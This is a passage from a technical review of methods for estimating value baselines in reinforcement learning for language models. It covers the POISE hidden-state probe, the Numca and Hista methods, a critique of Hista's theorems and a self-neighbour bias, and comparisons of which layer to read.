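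Part of the measured error comes from noise in the reference values, which are estimated from eight responses per prompt. Even a perfect estimator would have an MAE of 0.137 where the true value is 0.5, and 0.086 where it is 0.1 or 0.9. The probe's errors of 0.12 to 0.15 in the easier settings may therefore come largely from this noise.

The probe's usefulness can be roughly judged by comparing it with the average reward of seven other responses. By the same arithmetic, that average has a typical error of 0.19 on a prompt with a value of 0.5. The probe's measured errors on Qwen3-4B, from 0.141 to 0.234, are close to that, though it uses only one other response. At a value of 0.9, the seven-response average has a typical error of 0.11, which is harder for the probe to match. The probe is therefore most likely to replace a group average successfully on prompts whose outcome is uncertain, where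 a good baseline also matters most.

### Why POISE cannot credit single steps

A baseline predicted from a hidden state partway through a trace doesn't need a second response, because the state is computed before the next token is sampled and so can't depend on it. The baseline is valid for every later token for the same reason.

A value predicted from a hidden state is not a valid baseline for the tokens that came before that state. In the running example, the value after the first step is a valid baseline for the rest of the response, but using it for the first step itself reduces the average gradient to zero (third row of the table of baselines above). POISE reads hidden states at the end of the reasoning and uses one baseline for the whole response. Nearly all of the tokens come before those states and helped to produce them, so the baseline has to come from the other response.

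POISE estimates only the value of the prompt, so, like GRPO, it gives the same advantage to a mistake and to the step that corrects it. A more accurate probe would make the advantage less noisy, but it would still be the same for both steps. Choi and colleagues leave assigning credit to individual tokens for future work.

A baseline can also combine the two sources. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) lets a critic read the text so far and extra information that the policy doesn't see. The gradient estimate remains unbiased if the extra information is independent of the next token, given the text so far. The critic may therefore read a reference solution, or other responses to the same prompt and their rewards, but not later tokens of the response being scored or that response's reward.

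In one experiment on predicting the inputs and outputs of programs, Venkatraman and colleagues gave their critic three other responses and their rewards along with the partial response. Over three runs, an ordinary critic did slightly worse than the group average, while the critic with the extra responses did better than both, and its lead grew during training. They subtracted the estimates from the final reward, with λ = 1, so the gain came only from less noisy updates. The result suggests that other responses can also improve estimates partway through a response, but this critic is a separately trained model and needs extra memory and computation that POISE avoids.

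## Estimating value from similar states in other responses (Hista)

Chen and colleagues estimate value at many points within a response without training a probe, whereas POISE uses one baseline for the whole response. Their two methods, Numca and Hista, use the group of responses that GRPO already samples for each prompt. To estimate the value of a partial response, each method finds similar partial responses in the group and averages the final rewards of the full responses they come from. Numca finds them by comparing the numbers in the text, while Hista compares hidden states.

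### Grouping partial traces by their numbers

Numca searches each response for text that matches predefined numerical patterns. It treats every match as a milestone and represents a partial trace by the set of milestones reached so far. The estimated value of each set is the average final reward over all its occurrences in the responses to the same problem.

Suppose the model writes eight responses to a problem. Four reach the intermediate result 36, and three of those end with the right answer. The other four reach 32, and one of those ends with the right answer. Numca then gives a value of 0.75 to a partial trace containing 36 and 0.25 to one containing 32. These are the true values after the good and bad first steps in the running example, and Numca computes them without using hidden states.

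This works only when the numbers show how the solution is going. An essay-style answer or a short program may contain few numbers, so most of its partial traces fall into the same set and the estimate is close to the group average. Incidental numbers, such as dates or line counts, split the responses into many small sets, each with only one or two rewards to average. Numca also misses any step that introduces no new number, such as choosing a method of proof.

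The State Value Estimation Benchmark shows that Numca helps in only a narrow range of domains. In the number domain, where solutions involve many intermediate results, it had a mean absolute error of 0.132 with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, compared with 0.175 for the group average and 0.159 for a PPO critic. On general mathematics, its error was 0.194, slightly worse than the critic's 0.187. On science, general questions and programming, its error was within 0.003 of the group average's. In domains without clear numerical milestones, its estimates clustered more tightly around the group average than the critic's did.

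### How Hista compares two partial traces

Hista takes the last-layer hidden state at every token of each finished response. Comparing all of these vectors would be slow for long responses, so the program first compresses them with an exponential moving average:

m_t = α m_{t−1} + (1 − α) x_t

Here x_t is the hidden state at token t, and α is the weight on the previous average. The program then saves one average for every φ tokens. Chen and colleagues use α = 0.7 and φ = 5, so about 83% of each saved average comes from the latest five tokens.

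Next, the program estimates value at every 50th kept vector, or every 250 tokens. It represents the partial trace at each of these positions by all the kept vectors up to that point. A probe usually reads one hidden state, which may omit something the model wrote earlier. Hista compares whole sequences, so it depends less on the latest hidden state containing everything relevant.

The comparison uses a measure called MinDistance. For a sequence A that is at least as long as a sequence B, it is

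MD(A, B) = Σ_i min_j ‖a_i − b_j‖

For each vector in the longer sequence, the program finds the distance to the nearest vector in the shorter one. MinDistance is the sum of these distances. The matching vectors can be at different positions, so two solutions can be close even if one has an introduction 200 tokens longer or calculates two quantities in the opposite order. But every extra vector adds to the sum, so a much longer trace is usually far away.

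The program collects the partial traces of all responses to the same prompt and finds the k nearest neighbours of each one. The estimated value is a weighted average of their final rewards r_i:

V̂(s_t) = Σ ω_i r_i / Σ ω_i, where ω_i = 1 / MD(s_t, s_i)

Chen and colleagues use k = 66, which can be a large share of the available traces. For example, 40 responses of 1,000 tokens each give only 160 sampled positions, so the 66 nearest neighbours make up about two fifths of them.

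### From distances to advantages

Suppose a partial trace has three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4, and their responses received rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, which gives

V̂ = (1 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0) / (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) = 1.5 / 1.75 = 0.857

If the group average is 0.5, GRPO gives the next token an advantage of +0.5 when the response is correct and −0.5 when it is wrong (before dividing by the standard deviation). Using Hista's estimate as the baseline changes these to +0.143 and −0.857. The response was already likely to succeed, so the policy learns little from a success, while a failure suggests that something went wrong after this point. If the estimate is accurate, the two advantages average to zero, because the positive one occurs six times as often.

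The weights depend on the ratios between distances. If the same neighbours were at distances 100, 101 and 103, the estimate would be 0.672, almost the same as their unweighted average of 0.667. When the neighbours are about equally far away, the estimate depends much more on which neighbours are chosen than on their weights.

A weighted average also can't fall outside the range of the rewards it averages. When every response to a prompt is correct, Hista estimates a value of 1 everywhere and every advantage is zero, as in GRPO. POISE can still learn from such a prompt because its probe was trained on other prompts. But a probe needs thousands of labelled examples and becomes outdated as the policy changes. Hista compares states anew for each group of responses, so it has no fitted weights to become outdated, but it also can't use information about the policy from earlier prompts.

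### Accuracy across domains and models

The table gives the mean absolute error of the group average first and of Hista second. Both use 40 responses per problem.

| Model | Number | Math | Science | General | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 0.134 / 0.108 | 0.153 / 0.143 | 0.195 / 0.171 | 0.120 / 0.094 | 0.160 / 0.134 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0.178 / 0.132 | 0.161 / 0.139 | 0.195 / 0.166 | 0.176 / 0.132 | 0.154 / 0.118 |
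| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0.175 / 0.142 | 0.208 / 0.145 | 0.215 / 0.173 | 0.202 / 0.157 | 0.157 / 0.119 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.212 / 0.164 | 0.176 / 0.140 | 0.196 / 0.152 | 0.162 / 0.148 | 0.142 / 0.112 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking mode off | 0.183 / 0.127 | 0.146 / 0.125 | 0.156 / 0.129 | 0.141 / 0.120 | 0.182 / 0.180 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.223 / 0.146 | 0.223 / 0.139 | 0.166 / 0.144 | 0.147 / 0.107 | 0.108 / 0.078 |
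| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.144 / 0.093 | 0.173 / 0.135 | 0.226 / 0.182 | 0.164 / 0.103 | 0.135 / 0.089 |

Chen and colleagues tested ten models in five domains, and Hista had a lower error than the group average in all 50 cases. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, it also had a lower error than the PPO critic in every domain, although the critic had trained on the same data.

Averaged over the domains, Hista reduced the error by 15% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, 20% and 23% for the next two, and 19% for the largest, so the improvement doesn't grow steadily with model size. The reductions were larger for the two base models, which have had no instruction training, at 28% to 29%.

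Sampling two continuations from each trace is a stronger baseline. Hista had the lower error in 23 of the 50 cases, so the two methods are about equally accurate. Hista did worst against this baseline on Qwen3-8B-Base, where sampling two continuations was more accurate in every domain. In the number domain, most of this model's partial traces have nearly certain outcomes. Hista's error there was 0.093, compared with 0.144 for the group average, so it detected many of these nearly certain outcomes but far from all of them.

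Hista's estimates also differ from the group average in a more useful way than the critic's do. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, most of Hista's estimates were close to the group average, but in every domain some were about 0.5 higher or lower. A difference that large means almost all the weight went to correct responses or almost all of it went to wrong ones.

The benchmark results don't include a trained probe, so they don't show whether averaging neighbours' rewards is more accurate than fitting a linear formula to the same hidden states.

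### The choice of distance measure

Hista depends heavily on how it measures distance. Chen and colleagues tested two alternatives on the number domain with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The first compared vectors only at corresponding positions. The second kept MinDistance's matching but used one minus the cosine similarity as the distance, which ignores the vectors' lengths.

| Distance measure | MAE |
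|---|---|
| MinDistance | 0.142 |
| Vectors at matching positions | 0.208 |
| One minus cosine similarity | 0.226 |

Both alternatives did worse than the group average, which had an error of 0.178 for this model. Weighting all responses equally would have reproduced the group average, so these measures must have put too much weight on a few unhelpful rewards.

The cosine measure may do this because it exaggerates differences in distance. For vectors of equal length, one minus the cosine is proportional to the squared distance. Squaring the distances in the worked example changes them from 1, 2 and 4 to 1, 4 and 16, which raises the estimate from 0.857 to 0.952 and the nearest neighbour's share of the weight from 57% to 76%.

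The other settings matter much less. Using every token without smoothing gave an error of 0.140, almost the same as the default. Keeping every fifth token without smoothing raised the error to 0.157. Smoothing with a moving average lowered it to 0.142, which recovers most of the accuracy lost by skipping tokens. With one vector for every 25 tokens, the lowest error was 0.151. Spacing the sampled positions anywhere from 10 to 150 kept vectors apart gave errors between 0.142 and 0.148, and reading a different layer made little difference.

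With its default settings, Hista has an error of 0.142 in these tests but 0.132 in the main comparison, for the same model and domain. The runs must have differed in some way, so differences of a few thousandths between settings aren't informative. The gap between MinDistance and the alternatives is much larger than 0.01.

### What the two theorems prove

Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for Hista. Their first theorem concerns two partial traces whose continuations receive rewards R₁ and R₂. It states that the chance of equal rewards is inversely proportional to the distance between the traces:

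P(R₁ = R₂) ∝ 1 / MD

This can't be true, because the probability would exceed 1 once the distance became small enough. Even two continuations of the same trace can receive different rewards. If the trace has a value of 0.75, their rewards match with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625.

The proof establishes something weaker. It goes through the operations in a transformer one at a time and shows that each can increase the difference between two inputs by at most a certain factor. Combining these factors limits how different the hidden states can be when the model writes its answer, and therefore how different the answer probabilities can be. The result has the form

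P(R₁ = R₂) ≥ C − a × MD − b

where C is the chance that two answers drawn from the same distribution agree, a combines the factors from all the layers, and b allows for the text the model has yet to write. A smaller distance raises this guaranteed minimum. The actual probability could be anywhere above it, so the proof doesn't show that closer traces agree more often.

The minimum is also probably too low to be useful. If each layer could double a difference, 28 layers could multiply it by about 268 million. The allowance for future text remains even when the distance is zero, because identical traces can continue differently. If the right-hand side falls below zero, the inequality holds for any two traces.

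The extension to traces of different lengths contains a further error. It adds two agreement probabilities without then subtracting 1, as the usual rule does, so the guaranteed minimum can exceed 1 when the other terms are small. The theorem also assumes that a single token determines the final answer, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge doesn't generally hold for programming. The only evidence that Hista works on programming problems is therefore its good benchmark results.

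MinDistance gives much smaller errors than the matching-position distance, which is evidence for using it, but the theorem doesn't explain the difference. The proof begins with a simplified case in which each vector's nearest match is at the same position, so the two distances are identical. For traces of equal length, the same chain of inequalities would also work for the matching-position distance. The paper nevertheless describes the drop in accuracy with other distance measures as empirical support for the theorem.

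The second theorem compares the bias of a weighted average with that of a plain average. Let X be the value of a randomly chosen neighbour minus the value of the trace in question, and let W be the neighbour's weight. Then

bias of the plain average = E[X]

bias of the weighted average = E[X] + Cov(W, X) / E[W]

The covariance term is the correction due to weighting. The theorem assumes that this correction has the opposite sign to E[X] and at most twice its magnitude. It concludes that the weighted average has no more absolute bias than the plain one. But these assumptions hold exactly when the conclusion does, so the theorem only restates them.

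What would matter is a reason to expect the assumptions to hold. Chen and colleagues argue that neighbours with similar values are more likely to receive the same reward, so weighting by the probability of agreement should favour them. This is not generally true. For rewards of 0 or 1, two traces with values V_i and V_t agree with probability

P(R_i = R_t) = V_i V_t + (1 − V_i)(1 − V_t)

A trace with V_t = 0.6 agrees 52% of the time with another trace whose value is 0.6, and 60% of the time with a trace that always succeeds. If half the neighbours have a value of 0.6 and half have a value of 1, their plain average is 0.8. Weighting them by the exact probability of agreement gives 0.814, which is further from the true value of 0.6.

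Even when such weights improve the estimate, the improvement is small. In the running example, half the traces have a value of 0.75 after the first step and half have a value of 0.25. For a trace with a value of 0.75, weighting by the probability of agreement moves the estimate only from 0.5 to 0.5625.

Hista itself uses distances as weights, so it can do better than this theory suggests. It assumes that nearby hidden states have similar values, as nearest-neighbour methods usually do. The lower benchmark errors support that assumption better than either theorem does.

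The second theorem also leaves out variance. The average of 40 independent rewards has a standard deviation of about 0.08 when the value is 0.5. If most of the weight falls on five responses, the standard deviation is about 0.22. This can happen even with 66 neighbours, because all positions sampled from one response share its reward. A 4,000-token response provides 16 positions, so as few as five responses could supply all 66.

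The benchmark error includes both bias and variance, so Hista's lower error means that the reduction in bias outweighed any increase in variance with 40 responses. A smaller group, such as the 16 responses per prompt used in DAPO, would contain fewer close neighbours, and the variance would be higher.

### When a response is its own neighbour

A baseline computed partway through a response must not depend on what the model writes afterwards, but Hista's appears to. Chen and colleagues compare each partial trace with every other partial trace from the same prompt. This seems to include earlier and later traces from the same response, which all have that response's final reward. An example in their appendix, discussed below, makes sense only if those traces are included.

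In the worked example, suppose the neighbour at distance 1 comes from the response being scored. The baseline is then 0.857 if the response succeeds and 0.286 if it fails, because that neighbour's reward changes too. The advantages are +0.143 and −0.286. Using only the other two neighbours would give a baseline of 0.667 and advantages of +0.333 and −0.667. Including the response's own reward therefore shrinks both advantages to 43% of their proper size.

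In GRPO's group average, a response's own reward has a fixed weight, which only rescales the average update. In Hista, the weight depends on distance, and MinDistance makes traces from the same response unusually close because they begin with the same text. The vectors for that text are identical, so they add nothing to the distance.

We can roughly estimate the size of this effect by assuming 40 responses of 2,000 tokens each, which gives eight sampled positions per response, and assuming that every vector without an exact match adds the same amount to the distance. At the fourth position, the trace contains 200 kept vectors. It differs from the neighboring positions in the same response by only 50 vectors, and from traces in other responses by at least 200. The response's own reward then makes up about 20% of the estimate. This share is less than 3% at the first position and about 26% at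 the last. In a group average, it would be 2.5% at every position.

This share depends on how the response continues, as well as on the text so far and the other responses. In the same calculation, the share at the fourth position is about 10% if the response ends there and 20% if it continues for another 1,000 tokens. Longer responses therefore receive smaller penalties when they fail and smaller rewards when they succeed. This biases the update toward longer failures and shorter successes, although the scoring program rewards neither. If the share depended only on the text so far and the other responses, it would make some steps count less than others without changing the average direction of the update at any one step.

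The effect on benchmark accuracy could be the opposite. The benchmark cuts its partial traces from complete responses, so each response's reward is a real sample of what happens after the trace cut from it. If that response is among the 40 that Hista uses, its reward makes the estimate more accurate even when the hidden states contain no information about value.

Suppose a trace has a value of 0.75 and the group average is 0.5, so the group average is off by 0.25. An estimate that takes 75% of the group average and 25% of the response's own reward is 0.625 after a success and 0.375 after a failure. Its average error is 0.1875, a quarter less than the group average's. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Hista's error was 19% to 30% lower than the group average's, so responses' own rewards could account for a substantial part of that reduction if the benchmark includes them.

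Researchers could test this by repeating the benchmark without neighbours from the same response. Chen and colleagues released the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, along with additional responses sorted into correct and wrong ones. Excluding these neighbours during training would also correct the baseline. The estimate at each position would then depend only on the text so far and on other responses, which meets the condition for leaving the average gradient unchanged. Numca needs the same change if its averages include the response being scored, especially when a set of numbers occurs in only one response.

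### Responses with no close neighbours

Chen and colleagues use an example of four responses to explain why Hista sometimes does worse than a group average in training. Two responses are correct and two are wrong. Each passes through three intermediate states, and no state in one response is close to any state in another.

They argue that the value of an intermediate state then depends mainly on the continuations that pass through it. Only one response passes through each state, so the state's value is close to 1 if that response is correct and close to 0 if it is wrong. The first step of a correct response moves the estimate from 0.5 to 1, and the later steps hardly change it. The table compares the resulting advantages with those from a group average and from a version of Hista that excludes the response's own states, assuming for that version that the other three responses are equally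 far away.

| Part of the response | Group average | Hista, own states included | Hista, own states excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct response, first step | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.67 |
| Correct response, later steps | +0.5 | 0 | +0.67 |
| Wrong response, first step | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.67 |
| Wrong response, later steps | −0.5 | 0 | −0.67 |

Chen and colleagues interpret the middle column as emphasis on key reasoning steps. They argue that a group average is less precise but reinforces every step of a successful response, which may work better when a long solution needs all of its steps.

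The first step receives all the credit in this example because the responses separate there, which doesn't show that it was the important step. If one of the wrong responses began well and made its only mistake at the end, Hista would still penalize the good first step and give the mistake an advantage of zero. The estimate after the first step would be 0 because it comes from the response's own failure, even though success was still likely at that point.

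In the last column, the baseline is valid, but every step of a response receives the same advantage. Without close neighbours in other responses, Hista's estimate becomes an average over the rest of the group, which doesn't show which step mattered. Close neighbours are less likely when responses are long, because they have more opportunities to diverge, and when groups are small. Hista can assign credit to individual steps only where different responses pass through similar states and then reach different outcomes.

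## Which layer to read: middle or last

Hista reads the last layer of the language model, POISE reads layer 19 of 36, and most of the value-neuron probes read layers 2 to 4. All three predict reward to some degree, so the signal is present at more than one depth. Published comparisons show only small differences between layers, and a middle layer has no clear advantage over the last. However, crediting single steps requires accurate values on partial traces, and neither Hista's layer test nor POISE's compares a layer at half depth with the last layer on such traces.

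### Why a middle layer might be better

Training pushes the last layer's hidden state to contain the information needed to predict the next token. Middle layers feed later layers and can hold information that is useful for the rest of the solution but irrelevant to the next token.

Suppose the model in the running example has just finished its first step and will write "So" next, whether or not the step contained an error. If the last layer's state records only the next word, a probe can do no better than predict 0.5 in both cases. If a middle layer's state also records whether the step was correct, a probe there can predict the true values, 0.75 for a correct step and 0.25 for an incorrect one. The example exaggerates the contrast, because each layer adds to the vector it receives. Information from the middle layers therefore stays in the last layer's state unless later layers cancel it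 or add values large enough to obscure it.

Research on text embeddings, which are vectors that represent the meaning of a whole text, supports reading a middle layer. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) used each layer's output as an embedding and tested it on 32 tasks. In both transformers and state-space models, layers near the middle often gave better embeddings than the last one. The researchers argue that this is because middle layers discard some detail from the input but keep more of the useful information than the last layer does.

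Those tasks depend on what a text means, but value also depends on what a particular model can do with that text. Two models could represent a half-finished proof equally well and have very different chances of completing it. So the embedding results are a good reason to test middle layers, as Chen and colleagues did after citing them, but they aren't evidence that middle layers predict reward better.

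More direct evidence comes from *No Answer Needed* (Cencerrado, Padrés Masdemont et al., 2025), which trained linear probes on hidden states from the end of a question, before the model had written anything, to predict whether its answer would be correct. Across three model families with 7 to 70 billion parameters, predictive power rose through the early layers and levelled off in the middle ones, so the middle layers worked better than the early ones and about as well as the later ones. The probes were trained on trivia questions and transferred poorly to mathematical reasoning, the main use of the methods discussed so far.

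### Why the last layer might be better

The last layer's state is the result of the most computation. At each layer, attention can bring more information from earlier positions into the current one. Judging a partial solution may take several layers, for example to find an intermediate result, compare it with a condition in the problem, and recognize a contradiction. These steps may not be finished by a middle layer.

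The formula for missing information makes the trade-off precise. For a probe that reads layer l at position t, the lowest possible squared error is

E[Var(V(s_t) | h_t^l)]

The lowest mean squared error that any probe can reach at a given layer is the average variance of the true value among traces with the same hidden state at that layer. If each layer only transformed the vector at its own position, this limit could never fall from one layer to the next, because a function of a vector can't contain more information than the vector itself. But attention also brings in information from other positions, so the limit can fall or rise with depth, and we can't tell from theory alone which layer is best. A linear probe may also fail to reach the limit, because a layer may contain the value in a form that a linear formula can't extract.

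Reading the last layer is also simpler, because a developer who always uses it doesn't have to choose a layer for each model. Choosing the layer that scores best on a test set makes that layer look better than it is, since some of its lead over the others is luck.

PPO critics usually read the last layer too, but this is weak evidence that probes should, because training adapts a critic's last layer to predict value.

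Davidov et al.'s *Knowing When to Quit* provides more relevant evidence, because its early-stopping probe read the last layer of an unmodified model. The results show that this layer carries a useful signal while the model is still writing, but results from one layer can't show whether another would have done better.

### Hista's test on partial traces

Chen and colleagues tested five layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct in the number domain of their benchmark. They number the layers but don't say whether layer 1 is the first or the last, so the table gives both possible positions for each layer in the 28-layer model.

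| Index | MAE | Layer if index 1 is the last | Layer if index 1 is the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.142 | 28 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.144 | 27 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.141 | 26 | 3 |
| 6 | 0.146 | 23 | 6 |
| 10 | 0.142 | 19 | 10 |

Half depth is layer 14, so the test didn't include a true middle layer under either reading. The nearest layer was 19 or 10.

Index 1 is probably the last layer. The paper's other tests of single settings always include the default, and the default layer is the last. The error at index 1 also matches the default's error of 0.142, but this is weak evidence because index 10 has the same error.

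If index 1 is the last layer, accuracy in the test hardly changes over the final third of the model. The last layer would then be a reasonable choice, though an earlier layer could still be better.

The other reading would imply something more surprising. The state after the first layer mostly reflects the current token and what one round of attention has added. If Hista were as accurate with these states as with the last layer's, it would mainly be matching responses that use similar words, and its gains would depend little on what the later layers compute.

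The differences are too small to rank the layers. The number domain has about 5,000 partial traces from about 1,000 problems, which gives each average error a standard error of roughly 0.002 to 0.003. Comparing layers on the same traces is somewhat more precise, but the errors differ by at most 0.005 across layers. The default setting's error also differs by 0.010 between this set of tests and the paper's comparison of different models, which is twice the largest difference between layers.

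The range is also small compared with Hista's overall gain. For this model, the group average has an error of 0.178, so reading hidden states lowers the error by about 0.036. Changing the layer alters that gain by at most 14%.

The layers may have similar accuracy because Hista's neighbours appear to include other positions in the same response. The text these positions share produces identical hidden states at every layer, so the response's own reward could account for much of the accuracy at every layer and hide real differences in how well each one represents value.

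### POISE's sweep of 18 layers

Choi and colleagues ran a more thorough comparison on Qwen3-4B. They fitted POISE's linear probe to each odd-numbered layer from 1 to 35 and measured how well it predicted a prompt's success rate. The correlation with the reference values ranged from 0.807 at layer 1 to 0.834 at layer 19, slightly past the middle. The mean absolute error was lowest at layer 33 (0.120) and highest at layer 25 (0.132).

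The best layer therefore depends on which of the two measures is used. Layer 35, which is the last layer if the count starts at 0 and the second-to-last if it starts at 1, had a correlation of 0.827 and an error of 0.123, the same error as layer 19.

Averaging the results over each third of the model smooths out some of the variation between individual layers:

| Layers | Average correlation | Average MAE |
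|---|---|---|
| 1 to 11 | 0.816 | 0.129 |
| 13 to 23 | 0.828 | 0.127 |
| 25 to 35 | 0.826 | 0.125 |

The early layers have the lowest correlation and the highest error. The middle third has a slightly higher correlation than the final third, but also a slightly higher error.

The number of test prompts limits how much these figures can show. If the sweep used 1,024 held-out prompts, as most of the paper's comparisons with a critic did, the standard error of a correlation r is approximately

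(1 − r²) / √n = (1 − 0.834²) / √1024 ≈ 0.01

Two layers tested on the same prompts share much of this error, so the difference between them is more certain than either score. For example, if their predictions correlate at 0.95, the standard error of the difference is about 0.005. Layer 19's lead of 0.007 over layer 35 could then easily be chance, especially since layer 19 was the best of 18 layers. Its lead of 0.027 over layer 1 is much less likely to be chance.

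### The effect of the entropy features

POISE's probe also uses token entropy, and Choi and colleagues kept the entropy features at every layer. Mean entropy alone reaches a correlation of 0.780. Even a layer with no useful information would therefore have scored about 0.78, which makes the layers look more alike than they are.

Squaring the correlations shows how much the hidden states add. The squared correlation is the share of the variation in the reference values that a straight-line fit to the predictions explains.

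| Features | Correlation | Variation explained | Gain over mean entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean entropy only | 0.780 | 61% | – |
| With layer 1 | 0.807 | 65% | 4 points |
| With layer 19 | 0.834 | 70% | 9 points |
| With layer 35 | 0.827 | 68% | 8 points |

By this measure, layer 19 adds about twice as much as layer 1, and layer 35 adds nearly as much as layer 19. The estimate is rough because the sweep used three entropy statistics, while the first row uses only one.

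The entropy features may also put the last layer at a disadvantage. Entropy depends on the next-token probabilities, which the model computes from the last layer's state. That state may therefore repeat some of the information in the entropy features, while a middle layer may add something different. Layer 19 could be the best layer to combine with entropy without being the best on its own. A sweep across layers using hidden states alone would test this.

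Choi and colleagues also read the hidden states at the end of the prompt and the end of the reasoning from the same layer each time, though the best layer could differ between the two positions. The reasoning states predict value much better, so the sweep mostly reflects which layer works best for the reasoning states.

### How much the choice matters for a baseline

For a prompt-level baseline, the choice among these layers has little effect on the variance of the advantage. The baseline adds its mean squared error to that variance. If the errors are roughly normal, the mean squared error is about 0.023 for the best layer, which has a mean absolute error of 0.120, and about 0.027 for the worst, which has 0.132. Choosing the worst layer instead of the best would therefore add about 0.005 to the variance.

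The variance of the reward itself contributes 0.25 to the total when the success rate is 0.5, and 0.09 when it is 0.9. Reading the wrong layer would increase the total by about 2% in the first case and 4% in the second. A developer would probably gain more by adding prompts to the batch than by searching for the best layer.

The choice of layer could matter more when crediting individual steps with λ = 0. If a step raises the true value by only 0.05, modest errors in the estimates before and after it can reverse the sign of its credit. POISE's sweep doesn't test this case, because its probe estimates the value of the prompt from reasoning that is already complete.

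Neither paper's training results show whether a middle layer or the last layer works better. Choi and colleagues used layer 19 for both Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct-DPO in their main experiments, although they ran the sweep only on Qwen3-4B. Chen and colleagues used the last layer in all their training runs.

### Every layer predicts the correctness of a finished response

A third comparison covers every layer of a model, but only for complete responses. In *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solve problems from the MATH dataset. For each layer, they averaged the hidden states over all the tokens of a response, compressed the average to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, and used a linear classifier to predict from these numbers whether the response was correct.

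With five-fold cross-validation on 3,000 examples, accuracy was about 80% at each layer. The model solved 47% of the problems in the paper's MATH evaluation on a single attempt, so always predicting failure would be right a little more than half the time. The signal is therefore strong at every depth. The standard error of each accuracy is about 0.7 percentage points, so the experiment could have detected a large difference between layers but not a small one.

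Averaging over the whole response may explain why even the early layers do well. A hidden state from an early layer contains a lot of information about the token at its own position. The average of a thousand such states resembles a count of the words in the response, which can indicate the response's topic, sometimes its length, and whether the model kept revising its answer. The classifier can use these patterns even if no single state encodes an assessment of the solution.

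The test also pools different problems, and a classifier could detect a problem's difficulty from almost any layer. Similar accuracy across layers therefore doesn't mean the layers are equally good at distinguishing a promising attempt from a failing one on the same problem.

### Reading all the layers together

Guo and colleagues then avoided choosing a layer by using all of them. Their method, the Simple Weighted Intrinsic Feedback Technique (SWIFT), joins the hidden states from every layer into one long vector h_t for each token. A linear formula turns this vector into two numbers, a score r_t and a weight g_t between 0 and 1. The score for the whole response is the weighted average

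R = Σ g_t r_t / Σ g_t

The weights let SWIFT emphasize some tokens over others. It learns both formulas from responses labelled correct or incorrect. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SWIFT has about 270,000 parameters, compared with billions in an ordinary reward model.

Selecting among several responses to the same problem is a better test, because the problem's difficulty is the same for all of them. On MATH, choosing from 64 responses with SWIFT raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 47.2% to 62.6%. The best of the seven other reward models tested reached 53.4%. Hidden states therefore contain information about the quality of individual responses, at least once the responses are complete. These results don't show which layers contain that information, but Guo and colleagues report that training SWIFT on a subset of layers, rather than all of them, could improve it further.

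Joining all the layers would be harder for a probe that is refit during training. Guo and colleagues trained SWIFT on 48,000 responses per dataset and stopped early to limit overfitting, but POISE's buffer holds only 4,096 examples. Reading all 36 layers of Qwen3-4B at both positions would give POISE's probe 184,320 hidden-state inputs instead of 5,120, so it would need much stronger regularization or heavily compressed inputs to avoid fitting noise. Joining one middle layer and the last layer would only double the inputs and would also show whether the two layers contain different information.

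SWIFT's score isn't a ready-made value estimate for partial traces either. The score can be computed for an unfinished response, but SWIFT is trained only on complete responses, which doesn't ensure accurate scores for unfinished ones. PPO has the same problem when its critic is initialized from a reward model.

### Early layers and the end of the prompt

In most of their value-neuron experiments, Xu and colleagues read layers 2 to 4, which are much closer to the input than the layers used in the other studies. In the 48-layer Qwen-2.5-14B, these are all in the first tenth of the model. They also checked other layers of the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models and found that removing most of the coordinates had little effect there too. This result shows how few coordinates a probe needs within a layer, but it doesn't show which layer predicts reward best.

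Early layers give a modest signal at the end of the prompt. Across four models and two benchmarks, the probes' AUC averaged over layers 2 to 4 ranged from 0.59 to 0.73, with a mean of 0.67. Question length alone averaged 0.62, and it scored higher than the probe on both benchmarks for the smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. Xu and colleagues report each probe at its best level of pruning, which slightly inflates its score. Probes on early layers may therefore detect little more than surface features of a question.

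This fits the results in *No Answer Needed*, where predictive power kept rising until the middle layers. The state at the end of the prompt has to summarize the whole question in one vector, and two to four layers give attention few steps to gather the relevant parts.

Xu and colleagues' comparison included the linear probe from *No Answer Needed*, which averaged only 0.60. They reimplemented it in their own setup but don't say which layer it read. If it read layers 2 to 4, like their own probe, it was at a disadvantage, because its accuracy levelled off only at later layers. Its low score is therefore weak evidence against linear probes on middle layers.

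The value-neuron probes did much better at the end of the response than at the end of the prompt. The finished text may contain obvious signs of success or failure that a probe can detect even in an early layer. But the response-end test used Minerva Math, while the prompt-end test used MATH500 and ARC, so part of the difference could come from the datasets.

The choice of layer may matter more for predicting changes in value. Xu and colleagues used their dopamine probe to guide a search on MATH500, reading from what they call the optimal layer. Accuracy averaged 72.3% over three models, compared with 66.1% when the search chose steps at random. They don't identify the layer or give results for the others, so we can't tell whether the middle or the end of the model is better. If they chose the layer using the same problems, that choice also inflated the gain.

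### Why the studies differ

The table brings together the layer choices and comparisons. A dash means that the row describes a choice of layer rather than a comparison.

| Method or paper | Model | Target | Tokens read | Readout | Layers read | Best layer | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hista | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Value of a partial trace | All tokens so far | Nearest neighbours | 5 layers | Index 3 | MAE 0.141 to 0.146 |
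| POISE | Qwen3-4B | Value of the prompt | Last 10 of the prompt and of the reasoning, plus entropy | Linear | 18 layers | 19 by correlation, 33 by MAE | Correlation 0.807 to 0.834, MAE 0.120 to 0.132 |
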